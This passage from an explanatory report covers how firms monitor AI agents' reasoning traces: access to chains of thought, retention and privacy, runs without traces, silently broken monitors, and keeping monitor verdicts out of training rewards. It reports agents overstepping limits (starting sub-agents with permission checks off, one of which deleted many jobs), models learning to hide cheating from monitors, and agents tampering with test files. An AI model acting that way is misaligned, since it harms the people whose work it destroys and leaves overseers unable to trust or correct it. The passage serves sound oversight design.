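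A customer that sees only summaries of the reasoning should measure the monitor's error rates on those summaries. It could also ask the provider to run a monitor on the raw reasoning and return only the verdict, so the provider would not have to reveal the text. The customer would then need that monitor's error rates on runs like its own.

Outside evaluators sometimes get more of a model's thinking, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor the model's thinking, actions and network activity during each run. Anthropic does not specify in its guidance whether the testers will receive the full thinking.

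Developers who sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models and, where available, to the chains of thought. The Code is voluntary and leaves room to argue about what counts as adequate. The access is also meant for evaluators, so the Code gives a business customer like the stationery firm no right to see its own agent's reasoning.

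### Keeping records and protecting privacy

Stored traces let a team look for incidents that its monitors missed. In August 2026, while preparing transcripts for METR, Anthropic found some that its earlier search had missed. One contained a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic could not have found the January incident if it had deleted the transcripts after a month.

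Storing data also helps a monitor detect harm that builds up over many requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the company's plan to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts against a customer's own systems, and it caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests. But some customers had chosen a service that kept no data, and they would lose that protection under the plan.

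Traces are awkward to store because an agent may copy private information into them. The stationery agent might note a customer's address or an employee's salary while it works, and the firm would then hold a second copy outside the system that normally protects it. Privacy can also limit monitoring. In February Anthropic reported that a fairly small minority of its staff had opted out of monitoring, some because they worked with user data that needed protections the monitor could not provide. As a result, some work with sensitive data went unmonitored, even though a leak there would be serious.

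The firm could keep every trace for 30 days, then delete all but those from flagged runs and a random sample of the rest. Without the sample, it could not study what the monitor had missed. It should remove names and account numbers from the traces it keeps for longer, and give access only to the people who investigate alerts.

### When there is no trace

Sometimes an agent produces no trace, or the software fails to store it. If a monitor catches 80% of violations when it has a trace, but a fifth of violations occur in runs without one, it catches 64% overall. The firm should record runs without traces as unmonitored, because counting them as clean would hide the missed violations.

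*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident involving an employee whose AI use the company did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. The agent followed outdated instructions and started other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to check this against.

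If an agent's traces become unavailable, the firm can keep it running under a monitor that sees only its actions, provided the firm has measured that monitor's performance separately. The firm can also remove some of the agent's permissions until the traces return. For payments and messages to outsiders, the safest fallback is for the agent to wait for a person's approval, as long as these requests are rare enough for the person to read them properly.

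A broken monitor can be hard to notice because it produces no alerts, which is also what a working monitor produces when the agent behaves well. For eleven months, Anthropic ran a data-collection service without the classifiers that should have blocked dangerous biological requests, which affected about 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of their flags. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse. To catch such a failure sooner, a company can compare the number of runs its monitor has read with the number its agents have completed, and send a test violation through the live system every day.

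### Keeping verdicts out of training rewards

Developers who train agents must also decide whether to reduce the reward when a monitor flags a run. OpenAI's coding experiments showed that doing so can teach the model to hide its cheating. The monitor would then raise fewer alarms, and the developer could no longer rely on the traces to find out why.

Anthropic discovered that several configuration errors had accidentally caused a fraction of its training runs to reward or penalise the chain of thought. It froze changes to its training environments for about a month, rebuilt the system and added technical barriers against a repeat. When it later put a classifier into its riskier environments to stop escapes, it modified the classifier so that the model would have less incentive to evade it.

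Leaving flagged runs out of training puts less pressure on the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses than penalising them does, but some pressure remains. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and the monitor flags 80. If the developer discards those 80, the only cheating runs that still earn a reward are the 20 the monitor missed. Fixing the flaw that made cheating possible is better, because the model then gains nothing from cheating, whether or not the monitor detects it.

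Developers may still have reason to include verdicts in rewards. Process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps as well as good answers, might make models safer, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that future research could favour it even if traces became less informative. A developer who uses process supervision could keep one monitor out of training and use it only to measure what the model has learned to hide.

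The stationery firm does no training, but it can create a milder version of the same problem. If its staff try twenty sets of instructions for the agent and keep the one that produces the fewest flags, those instructions may make the agent tamper less, or they may only make it write less about tampering. The monitor's results would look the same in both cases, so the firm has to count the test files the agent edited to find out which happened.
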